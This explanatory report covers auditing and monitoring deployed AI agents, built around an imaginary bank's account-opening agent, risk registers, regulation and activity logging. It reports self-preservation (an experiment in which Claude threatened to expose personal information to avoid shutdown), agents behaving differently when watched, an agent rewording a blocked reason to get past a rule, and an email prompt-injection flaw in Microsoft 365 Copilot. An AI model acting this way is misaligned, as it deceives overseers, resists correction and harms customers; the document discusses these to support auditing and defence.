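# Auditing and monitoring AI agents after deployment

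## What it means to audit and monitor an agent after release

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on other systems. Developers usually test an agent before they release it. Auditing and monitoring it afterward means finding out whether the test results still hold once it deals with real customers and money. People watch what the agent does, repeat tests, and judge the evidence against criteria they set beforehand. Accountants have tried something similar on company computer systems since the late 1980s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

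### The bank's agent and the people around it

Suppose a bank uses an agent to open customer accounts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) briefly describe such a case in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, with agents that verify identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. The bank in this example is imaginary, as are its numbers and mishaps. An applicant uploads a passport scan and a payslip. The agent reads them, calls an identity-checking service, requests a credit history from a credit bureau and compares the name with a sanctions list. It then passes the application on or flags it for a compliance officer. A chatbot could explain these steps to the officer, but the agent carries them out itself.

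*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system able "to perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way". Today's agents do this with a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), a memory, and tools, which are functions the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026) separates three properties that people tend to confuse. Autonomy is how far the agent gets without asking anyone, and it depends on how the agent is configured. Goal complexity depends on the model and its memory. The action space, the set of things the agent can do, depends on its tools. An auditor who looks only at the model will therefore miss important differences between agents. Two banks could buy the same model and end up with one agent that prepares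 a file for an officer and another that opens the account by itself.

A run is one execution of the agent on one applicant, from instruction to end. A trace is the time-ordered record of a run (inputs, tool calls, results, messages and approvals).

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The bank is the deployer, which uses the agent for its own purposes. The user is the clerk who gives the agent its files and reads its output. The affected people are the applicant, who may never learn that an agent handled the application, and the stranger whose stolen passport somebody else uploads. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines an auditor as anyone with authority to examine the system for a specific purpose, so the auditor could be a bank employee or an outside firm. The regulator supervises the bank and can ask for evidence.

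A company that deploys an agent can't easily shift blame to the software. Gabriel and colleagues recount that an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022, and that a tribunal held the airline to the offer in February 2024. That chatbot could only make promises, whereas the bank's agent may be able to open the account itself.

### Evaluation, monitoring and auditing

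An evaluation is a planned test under conditions that the tester chooses. Before launch, the bank gives its agent 500 made-up applications, 40 of them with forged passports, and counts how many forgeries the agent catches. The result is a measurement, such as 38 out of 40. The tester can compute it because they made the forgeries and know the right answers.

Monitoring means continually watching an agent's real runs for failures. In these runs, nobody knows the right answer in advance, because an applicant who submits a forgery won't disclose it. The bank can set up a monitor, which is a rule, a classifier or another AI model that examines traces and raises alarms. A simple rule could raise an alarm whenever the agent passes an application without having called the identity service. An alarm is most useful while somebody can still act on it.

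An audit assesses evidence against stated criteria and ends in a reported judgement. The evidence may include evaluation results, alarms, traces, policy documents and interviews. Waltersdorfer and colleagues tie auditing to concrete questions, such as whether a platform that pools health data checked consent when it collected the data. For the bank, the question might be whether the agent consulted the sanctions list in every run that ended in an approval. The auditor can report either the answer or that the traces are inadequate to determine it.

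An audit's result can depend on its stated criteria. COMPAS is a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarms disproportionately affected Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that a statistical auditing tool supports both claims, because each uses a different definition of fairness. If a bank asks an auditor only to check that its agent is "fair", the result will be open to the same dispute.

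Timing separates auditing from monitoring too. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, set three conditions for monitoring: constant measurement of the process, standards for how it should function, and a chance for management to step in promptly when something deviates. On this view, ordinary auditing does not meet these conditions because it reviews past activity. An auditor who discovers in June that the agent accepted a forged passport in March can report it, but the account has already been open for three months.

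### Why a result from before release goes out of date

Suppose the bank approves the agent based on its 38 out of 40. The measured behaviour of the approved version is the baseline. Drift is any change in behaviour after approval, and it has at least four possible causes.

The developer updates the model. The new version is better at most tasks, but it reads the printed strip on passports slightly differently and now catches 31 forgeries out of 40, even though the bank has changed nothing. Something similar happened to users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023. Gabriel and colleagues write that an update added safeguards and changed the underlying language model, and many users reportedly felt that their companion had become less human. An update can also affect many organizations at once, so every bank using the passport-checking model would start missing forgeries on the same day.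 Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observed in *Machine behaviour* that a change in one driverless car can reach millions of others at once through a software update, and Stein warns of the same thing with agents, many of which run on the same few models.

An agent's behavior can change after release because its memory grows, even if its model stays the same. Suppose that in the third week a compliance officer waives proof of address for a student who has just moved into a hall of residence, and the agent stores a note about it. By the fifth month, the agent waives proof of address for anyone who mentions a university. The pre-release evaluation could not have caught this because it began with an empty memory. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) pointed out in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* that an adaptive system can be compliant at one moment and not at a later one.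 They were thinking mainly of systems that keep learning, and noted that many AI systems use fairly static models. An agent with a memory falls between the two, because its model is fixed but the stored notes it reads before acting can change.

Changes to the agent's data and tools can also cause problems, whether they come from a supplier or from the bank itself. Suppose the credit bureau used to leave a field blank for people without a credit history and now sends a zero. The agent treats the zero as a terrible score and flags nearly every recent immigrant. Vadlamani and colleagues stress that a failure can come from parts of the system other than the model, or from how the parts fit together. And if the bank adds a tool that lets the agent open accounts directly, the old evaluation no longer covers the most consequential thing the agent does.

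Finally, the agent comes to deal with different people and different agents. Forgers work out which scans get through and send more of them. Honest applicants hear that "self-employed" triggers a flag and write "consultant" instead. Some applicants use their own agents to fill in the form, so the bank's agent has to deal with software it was never tested with. In financial markets, for example, Rahwan and colleagues point to flash crashes, sudden collapses in price, as unintended consequences of interactions between trading algorithms. A firm that tests its algorithm only in isolation is unlikely to foresee such a crash.

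These works explain how test results decay and give examples, but they do not measure how fast, so the bank cannot use them to work out how long its score of 38 out of 40 will remain valid. If the developer or supplier announces a model update or a new tool, the bank can re-test the agent that day. The agent's memory and the habits of forgers shift a little every week, so for these the bank needs to test on a fixed schedule and use statistical tests to separate drift from ordinary variation. Both cases fall under continuous auditing, in which an organisation repeats an audit on a schedule or whenever a change triggers it, instead of auditing once before release.

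### Where continuous auditing came from

Financial auditors traditionally checked the books once a month or once a year, after the fact. In 1989 Groomer and Murthy proposed a way to continuously capture the information auditors need from inside a company's database. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) described a working system, the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS), which AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for internal auditors who faced large paperless systems running in real time.

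Vasarhelyi later described how CPAS worked. It took copies of reports that a billing system already produced for managers, sent them to a separate workstation and extracted figures from them. Some checks compared a single figure with a standard, such as the number of bills held back because of a serious error. Others tested a relation between figures, such as whether dollars billed equaled invoices received, minus the value of those that failed checks, plus or minus the change in invoices held over. A large enough gap set off an alarm. The four levels of alarm ranged from faults in the auditing system itself to a warning to top management of a serious crisis. CPAS ran tests every day that auditors would normally perform once a year, and the auditor dealt only with the exceptions.

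The imaginary bank could copy some of this almost unchanged. For example, applications received should equal accounts opened, plus refusals, plus files still in progress. But no such equation can check whether the agent judged a passport well, which is the harder part of auditing an agent. Vasarhelyi conceded that even in billing, most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the alarm thresholds.

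In finance, continuous auditing is more developed in theory than in practice. Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, who favour the method, called its adoption "nominal" in *Continuous Auditing* (2018), although companies such as Siemens and IBM were exploring parts of it. They also said that nobody had yet studied empirically whether it improves audit quality. They describe an assumption that the controls are working if the system reports no exceptions. That assumption should worry anyone who applies the method to agents, because there may be no exceptions only because nobody wrote the right rule.

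In 2022 Minkkinen and colleagues explicitly extended continuous auditing to AI. They defined it as a nearly real-time electronic support system that automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They scored existing AI auditing tools on six criteria and found few that were directly suitable. In 2024 Waltersdorfer and colleagues still described AI audits as manual, laborious and mostly one-off. Their blueprint, AuditMAI, came from two industrial projects, one extracting information from environmental permits and the other the health-data platform. They knew of no set of tools that met all their requirements, which ranged from picking the relevant records to making them easy to analyse. Neither project involved an agent that acts on other systems as the bank's agent does, so AuditMAI is more relevant to the history of continuous AI auditing than to its current practice.

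In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues proposed a research programme called "machine behaviour". They complained that the people who studied AI systems were mostly the people who built them, and that these builders mostly checked whether a system did its intended job. They wanted to study machines as biologists study animals, together with the environment in which they act, at three scales: the single machine, groups of machines, and machines mixed with people. They used "agent" loosely, to include simple algorithms, but the proposal fits the bank rather well. The agent may perform exactly as it did in testing while the compliance officer, after a few months of sensible flags, stops reading them before clicking, and an auditor who examines only the agent will miss this.

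### How far agents act rather than advise

People can ignore bad advice from an agent, but they may not have that chance when it acts directly, so it matters how often agents do so. Stein's study, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that the share of "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen repeat this figure.

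Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. MCP is currently the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the tools into three classes: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for instance by editing a file or sending a payment. Human validators agreed with its classifications 81% of the time. Stein then matched 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, to monthly download counts from two public software registries.

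The 27% and the 65% are shares of those downloads. Installing a server once counts as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers four tools that read files and six that change them, a single installation adds six uses to the action count, even if the agent only reads. The count also leaves out cached copies, private mirrors and servers that run remotely, and Stein cautions that it may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what runs routinely in production. Stein writes of "usage", and Srikumar and Nguyen of tools that agents "use", but downloads support only the weaker claim that developers increasingly install tools that can act, not that 65% of what agents do is action.

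The shift toward action tools still seems real, though, because their share rose even more among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Action tools make up only 36% of all published tools, so the growth reflects which tools people choose to install, especially general ones that control a browser or a whole computer. Servers for software development and other IT tasks account for 90% of downloads. Finance is small by comparison, but the number of public servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A bank's internal tools would probably not appear in such a dataset.

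### Constraining agents instead of watching them

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted, and that a deployer who relies only on constraints is assuming someone can predict the failures. They are responding to what they call a reasonable objection, that if the danger lies in an agent's tools, the deployer should limit what the agent can do and put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, instead of letting it act and watching it.

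The objection has considerable support. Agents in production have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and Stein traces such incidents to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. Monitors can also detect problems late. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

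Their reply also claims slightly too much. To set a constraint, someone must foresee the harm, but not how it will happen. One of their examples of a less predictable failure is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email the agent instructions to send out a user's sensitive files. An agent with no means of sending files out could not have done so, however the attacker tried to trick it.

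The reply holds for harm that consists of permitted actions. The bank's agent must be able to flag applicants to do its job, and no sandbox will stop it from flagging too many people with foreign surnames. Each flag may look defensible by itself, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of runs. General-purpose tools make this problem worse because, as Stein notes, the same browser tool can download malware as well as a file the agent needs, and a simple ban would stop both.

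However, monitoring also depends on predicting what could go wrong. A fixed rule catches only the problems its writer thought of. Comparison with a baseline catches more, because a jump in flags for one group of applicants will show up even if nobody guessed the cause, such as a zero in a credit bureau's reply. But someone at the bank must already have decided to count flags by group.

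## Agreeing on the risks to look for

The bank decides what to count by writing down its risk assumptions before anyone gathers evidence. Each assumption specifies what can go wrong, under which conditions, and how often the bank will tolerate it. The bank keeps its assumptions in a register, and it helps a great deal if the developer, the suppliers and the auditor use the same one.

### What a risk assumption contains

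A risk description should specify what to test and who is responsible for testing it. "The agent might accept a forged passport" is a reasonable worry, but it specifies neither. A bank could instead write that the agent might approve an application with a forged passport, probably because a model update has changed how it reads the printed strip. The bank expects this mainly with low-resolution scans in the month after an update. It will tolerate 2 misses in 40 test forgeries, and the fraud team watches for them. If most of the forgeries that get through are sharp scans, the bank's assumption about low-resolution scans is wrong.

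This version contains a failure, a cause, the conditions, a tolerable rate, a responsible party and a finding that would overturn it. The failure and the cause need separate entries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls a condition that makes failure more likely a "risk factor" and the specific way a system fails a "failure mode". Several risk factors can lie behind one failure, and each of them can produce other failures too. The bank needs to record the cause to know which runs to examine, and the failure to know what to count.

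The bank has to choose the tolerable miss rate itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) follows the international risk management standard ISO 31000, which separates identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and how bad it is, and evaluating whether that is acceptable. The paper covers only the first two steps, because the third depends on the deployment and on how much risk the organisation is willing to take. A published list of risks can therefore include forged passports, but it can't establish that 2 misses in 40 are acceptable and 9 are too many. The bank should also set the rate before it sees any results, because 9 misses will be easier to rationalise once the updated agent has made them.

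People easily confuse a failure rate above the tolerable limit with a finding that overturns an assumption about how the agent fails. If the agent misses 9 of 40 forgeries after an update, mostly on poor scans, it has failed in the way the bank assumed it would. If it misses forgeries on sharp scans in a month without an update, the bank was wrong about the cause and conditions and has been examining the wrong runs.

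### Why the parties need the same register

Suppose a second bank uses an agent from the same developer, and the two banks want to pool their results. The first bank tested its agent on 200 forged passports and reports that it missed 10, or 5%. The second looked back over 20,000 accounts and found that forgers had opened 10 of them, or 0.05%. The second figure is a hundred times lower, but it is a share of all accounts, so it also depends on how many forgers applied. If only 100 did, the second agent missed 10% of them, twice the first agent's rate. The banks can calculate this rate only if the second bank also counted the forgeries its agent caught.

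Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations can agree on a fixed message format and still attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline" or "authorised". Each agent acts on its own reading, so no error message appears. For example, the bank's identity-checking service might return "verified" to mean that the applicant's face matches the photograph, while the bank's agent takes it to mean that the passport is genuine. They suggest that the organisations define key terms in their binding agreement and back this up with joint tests.

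A shared register also establishes who monitors each risk. Without one, the developer may assume that the bank tests each update on the bank's own documents, while the bank assumes that the developer did so before releasing it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this a "many-hands problem", in which control and knowledge are so scattered that no participant sees the whole risk. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but can't foresee what will happen with one bank's tools, and the bank has to rely on the developer for information about the model.

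Researchers, AI developers and government officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 tried to divide these duties. For example, the agent's developer builds the logging of the agent's actions, and the deployer adapts it to its own setting and protects the logs from tampering. They are less definite about who checks for drift. They insist that the check must not rely on the agent's own reports, but say that the developer may build it, the cloud platform may provide it, or someone independent may run it. Each of the three could easily assume that another is responsible, so the bank's register should name one team.

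### What the published lists cover

The Singapore participants set out ten principles. Three concern design. An agent should have only the permissions its task needs (least privilege), others should be able to tell which agent acted and for whom (traceable identity), and people should be able to reconstruct its actions from a record (auditability). Three concern testing and release. Tests should match the agent's autonomy and setting (validated deployment), and the agent should withstand attack (adversarial resilience) and not set off failures among other agents (multi-agent stability). The other four apply once the agent is running. Someone should check that it still behaves as approved (runtime assurance), and people should be able to stop it (interruptibility), understand its decisions (legibility), and should make certain decisions themselves (human oversight).

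The participants pair each principle with a hazard, but several of the hazards, such as "Agent actions are not recorded", are missing safeguards rather than harms. An auditor could find good logs, tight permissions and a working stop button at the bank while the agent keeps opening accounts for forgers. The principles also leave out risks that an agent inherits from its underlying model, unless acting as an agent makes them worse. A misread passport is probably one of the risks left out. The participants say their list of hazards isn't exhaustive and finding new sources of risk remains an open problem.

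Singapore's government has its own, separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released on 22 January 2026 according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026). The framework asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set. The bank can use these triggers to decide where to look without needing a theory of why the agent fails. Opening an account is high-stakes, and thirty approvals in one night for the same address would be unusual behaviour.

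The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from the software security group Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), includes cascading failure, in which a single fault spreads from agent to agent and grows into harm across the system. OWASP recommends capping in advance how much damage one fault can do and checking every sensitive tool call against a written rule. For the bank, that could mean limiting how many accounts the agent may open in an hour. OWASP also treats mismatched meanings between agents as something an attacker could exploit, so a forger who learned what "verified" meant to each side could take advantage of the difference. A security list like this one is less useful for deciding how many honest immigrants the bank may wrongly flag.

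*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by how agents relate to one another. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. The credit bureau's misread zero would be an example if the bureau also ran an agent. In conflict, agents have different goals, as when an applicant's agent tries to get the account opened quickly and the bank's agent is supposed to check the documents first. In collusion, agents work together against somebody else's interests. Gardhouse and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where researchers showed that pricing algorithms had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense.

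The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues sorts systems of agents into tiers by who governs the agents on each side. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the next, several organisations accept common rules. In open environments, agents deal with unfamiliar agents under no central authority. Each tier keeps the risks of the one before and adds new ones, and the deploying organisation can control less by itself. The bank could easily place itself in the wrong tier. It built its agent to deal with human applicants and may think it governs the whole system, but once an applicant uses their own agent to fill in the form, the bank is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

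The bank's register should begin with the agent's own mistakes, which neither multi-agent work covers, and add failures between agents where suppliers or applicants' agents are involved. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, but that is not a share of all agent failures. Their own conversations with companies suggest that firms still rarely connect agents deliberately, and that agents facing customers usually have narrow jobs, such as turning submitted documents into structured data. The bank's agent is close to that description.

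### The assumptions built into the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before agents were widely used. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: people can draw a boundary around an AI system when they deploy it, its risks stay fairly stable, and each participant has a clear role. They think all three become unreliable with agents. The bank's agent is a useful test because it has a narrower job than many of the agents they have in mind.

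Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends partly on its purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about general-purpose agents, whose uses nobody can list in advance. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, partly address this concern. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider (roughly, its developer) excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

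The bank's agent has an easily stated purpose, opening accounts, so in that sense the boundary holds. But the bank can make the agent far more consequential without changing that purpose, as it does when it adds the tool that lets the agent open accounts directly. Under the Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, and a 2026 amendment spells out how the original provider must normally help. Adding the tool wouldn't trigger that transfer.

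The assumption of stable risks is less clear-cut than the criticism suggests. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously for as long as the system exists. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and consistent performance, and calls for resilience to errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. The credit bureau's change from a blank to a zero seems to be such an error. Gardhouse and colleagues object that "accuracy" means little where no answer is clearly correct, as when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. The objection doesn't apply to the passport check, since a passport is either forged or genuine, but it does apply to the agent's decisions about whom to flag as suspicious.

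They have a stronger point about Article 9, which covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The developer can do little if the compliance officer stops reading flags or forgers learn which scans get through. The bank can act, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's only performance-related duties for deployers of high-risk systems are logging and monitoring.

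The assumption of clear roles fails most plainly. The agent depends on the credit bureau and the identity service, but neither is a model provider or a system provider under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers share information, so if the bank wants the bureau to announce changes to its data format, the contract should require it. Banks also answer to financial regulators, so the Act's light duties on deployers probably leave a smaller gap here than they would at an online shop. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest looking to contract law, tort law and financial regulation for what the Act doesn't cover.

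### Should the list include deliberate misbehaviour?

An agent can fail because it isn't good enough at its job, or because it pursues a goal in a way its users would never have accepted. Some risk lists set aside the second kind of failure. In 2025 Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliability because they said most of the risk organisations then faced came from agents with too little capability rather than from strategic deception. The ten Singapore principles cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but leave out agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goals.

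There are practical reasons for this. The bank can make 40 forged passports, but it has no obvious way to create 40 opportunities for betrayal and count the results. An untestable row may also distract people from the testable ones.

On the other side, Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. The agent found out that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment shows that a model can do this in a constructed scenario, but not how often it would happen in a bank. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act, already makes loss of control one of four risks that they must assess. (The others are cyber offence, harmful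 manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.)

A better argument for inclusion is that this behavior could undermine the tests. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect someone to be watching and behave differently otherwise. If the bank's agent did that, its score on the 40 forgeries would be weak evidence of how it handles real applicants, and the other rows of the register would be unreliable too.

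The bank can test for deliberate misbehaviour without determining what the agent intends. It can add made-up applications, disguised as real ones, to the live queue and compare the results with those of its ordinary tests. A large gap might have another cause, such as worse scans in the live queue, but the bank would want to know about it either way. Deliberate misbehaviour therefore belongs in the risk register, as long as its entry describes something people can count.

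### Does a common list give everyone the same blind spots?

If every bank copies the same risk register, they will all miss the risks it omits, and a forger who gets past one bank can try the same trick on the rest. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study concerns errors shared by models, so it supports the worry about shared registers only by analogy. It would apply more directly if several banks asked language models to draft their registers.

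With separate registers, though, the banks would be back to comparing 5% with 0.05%. They can mostly avoid this by sharing definitions and a core set of rows, to which each bank adds its own. The order of work also matters. Reid and colleagues suggest that when a group of AI agents votes on an answer, each agent should answer before seeing the others' answers, so that the first doesn't sway the rest. People can easily take the same precaution by having the fraud team, the compliance officers and the auditor each write down what worries them before anyone opens a published list.

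The bank should also examine some runs that no row points to. Otherwise it will find only the failures it expected.

### A register for the bank's agent

Here is a register with four assumptions. The tolerances are illustrative, and another bank could reasonably choose others.

| Failure | Suspected cause and conditions | Tolerable rate | Who watches | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
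| The agent approves a forged passport | A model update changes how it reads the printed strip; poor scans in the month after an update | 2 misses in 40 test forgeries | Fraud team | Most missed forgeries are sharp scans |
| The agent waives proof of address without good reason | Stored notes about past exceptions; applicants who mention a university | 1 in 200 approvals | Compliance team | The agent does it as often with an empty memory |
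| The agent wrongly flags an applicant who has no credit history | The credit bureau changes its data format; the weeks after a change | 5 in 100 such applicants | Data team | The agent wrongly flags other applicants just as often |
| The agent catches fewer forgeries when the test is disguised | The agent recognises ordinary tests; made-up files that look artificial | A gap of 5 percentage points, with 200 forgeries in each kind of test | Internal audit | The gap disappears once the scans are of equal quality |

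Suppose the agent handles 1,000 applications a week and the bank's staff have time to examine 100 runs closely. In the week after a Monday model update by the developer, the agent approves 60 applications with poor scans. Staff check all 60, because a forger can empty an account before anyone closes it. They also check all 15 runs in which the agent waived proof of address, and 15 of the 40 in which it flagged someone without a credit history. They pick the last 10 at random from the runs that no row covers. The fourth row selects no real runs, since internal audit has to plant the disguised forgeries itself.

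Two months later there has been no further update, but the bureau announces a new data format. The bank keeps the same tolerances but now expects trouble under different conditions, so staff check only 10 of the approvals with poor scans and use the time saved to examine every flag on an applicant without a credit history.

The division also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Reid and colleagues note that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments for this reason. If the agent only prepared files for an officer, who then looked at each passport, the bank could check far fewer of the 60 poor scans. If the agent opens accounts itself, checking all 60 is easier to justify. If the 10 random runs keep turning up a failure that isn't in the register, the bank needs to add a fifth row for it.

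## Recording what agents do and for whom

The bank's staff can examine 100 runs a week only if each run leaves a record of more than the agent's final decision. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to learn who uses agents, where and for what. An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens. An activity log keeps some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later. The paper presents these as options that need more study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

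Real-time monitoring doesn't have to leave a record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes abusive text messages without keeping the conversation, and note that some cloud providers already offered business customers language models on similar terms, without logs. With such a service, the bank could stop a run that skips the identity check. But if an applicant complained in June about a refusal in March, nobody could work out what the agent had done. The bank therefore also needs a log, and it has to decide what to record before the first complaint arrives.

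### Identifying the agent and whoever it acts for

Suppose the bank runs 20 copies of its agent at once. Three already use the developer's new model, and one has the stored note about students and proof of address. If the log records only that "the account agent" approved an application, an auditor can't tell which copy did it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) attach identifiers to an agent instance, meaning the model together with one user's interaction history, tools and memory. They compare the identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program. The bank should also log the model version and the state of the memory, because an instance can keep its identifier while its behaviour changes.

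The bank then has to choose which messages carry the identifier and who can read it. A request to another company's software can carry it in a header, but an image would need a watermark, which a determined user may be able to remove. Chan and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that identifiers matter most for significant actions, such as purchases, and that different people could see different amounts of information. The bank might give the credit company the exact identifier but tell the applicant, by letter, only that an AI agent handled the file. An "agent card" could add the model's test results, the instance's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it.

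It is harder to say whom the agent acts for, so the record should name the clerk, the bank and the applicant separately. If the applicant uses their own agent to fill in the form, that agent acts for the applicant. In 2025 Chan and colleagues defined identity binding as authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They think this can help even when the person named isn't fully responsible, because the employer or a manager who reviews the agent's work may share responsibility.

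Existing logins can record some of what agents do and for whom. Many services issue OAuth tokens, which let a program use an account on someone's behalf. A token can connect an action to an account at one service, but it can't link the same agent's activity across several services, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. IP addresses don't solve this problem either, because they change and people share them.

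An identifier doesn't have to expose the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there is a good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent's owner without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches the agent's inputs for it. Simply worded canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to hide. For owners who are hiding, the paper proposes canaries that survive paraphrasing and that an agent can't filter out without doing its task worse. The method requires a vendor that can see the agent's inputs, so an owner who runs a downloaded model on their own computer would probably escape it.

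Identifiers also bring risks. Thieves can steal them, and attackers can use them to find and target the agents that move money. If an identifier comes with a certificate, anyone relying on it needs to know who checked it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often performed no checks, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those without its seal. Presumably the least trustworthy websites had the most to gain from the seal. A certificate that was accurate when issued may also go out of date as the agent keeps operating.

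### Choosing which events to record

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's user-facing and system-facing interactions. User-facing interactions include instructions, answers and approvals, while system-facing interactions include calls to tools and services and the handing of tasks to other agents. Ordinary logs tend to record system-facing interactions in fragments, such as "payment executed", without the instruction or approval behind the action.

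Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft dates from May 2026 and expires on 19 November 2026, and its field names are placeholders. Its intended status is informational, so it wouldn't become a standard even if the IETF published it, but it is still a useful plan for a log.

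One proposal has four types of record. If a bank used an agent to process account applications, an interaction record would hold a clerk's instruction to process an application, and an action record would hold the agent's search of the sanctions list. A delegation record shows who handed a task to whom, with what permission and until when. An authorisation transition record shows a change in what the agent may do, such as when a compliance officer lets it open an account that it could previously only prepare. Read in order, the authorisation transition records show what the agent was permitted to do at any moment of the run. The bank needs that history to tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions or had been given too many.

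According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), records should be detailed enough to support an auditor's verdict. The verdict must state what the agent did, in what context, whether the action complied with a rule, who was responsible and how well the evidence is protected. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, and the paper proposes measures for each.

For actions, Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of actions logged, from fidelity, the share of required details recorded for each one. Suppose a bank's agent searches the sanctions list 1,000 times, and each log entry should include the time, the name searched, the version of the list and the result. If the log includes all 1,000 searches but only the time and result of each, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 50%. Suppose also that the agent must search the applicant's full legal name before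 approving an account. Without the name field, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed this rule in any of the runs, and logging more searches the same way won't help. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible result, alongside "complied" and "violated". If the bank has ten such rules and three of them need the missing field, an auditor can use the log to check the other seven, or 70% of the rules.

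Context covers the steps between actions. The agent might try to approve an application, be blocked by a rule because proof of address is missing, rewrite the reason as "student" and succeed on the second attempt. If the log contains only the second attempt, the approval will look routine. Nian and colleagues find that current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate phases. Traces also tend to show what each step did but not what information it relied on. The bank's log should include the stored notes the agent read before it waived proof of address, or nobody will connect the waivers to the note from the third week.

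Under their definition, a run is auditable if every main measure passes a threshold chosen for the deployment. They don't say what the thresholds should be, so a bank could make almost any agent "auditable" by setting them low. The bank should fix the thresholds in advance, as it does with the tolerable rates in its risk register.

They also try to show that most agents fall short today, but their evidence is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, and 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan measured security, not whether an auditor could reconstruct a run, though an unsafe tool can corrupt the record of what happened. Several of the projects are also research software that no bank would use to open accounts.

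### How far the common trace formats have come

The bank will probably want to use an existing format rather than invent its own. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common way to record what software does, and many monitoring products can read its output. Its basic unit is the span, which records when one operation started and ended and links it to the operation that triggered it. The spans from one run form a tree, which suits an agent that calls tools and other agents.

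OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are unfinished. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development". According to the database company Greptime (2026), recent versions added details of tool calls, conventions for the Model Context Protocol and a requirement to name the tool in each tool span. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

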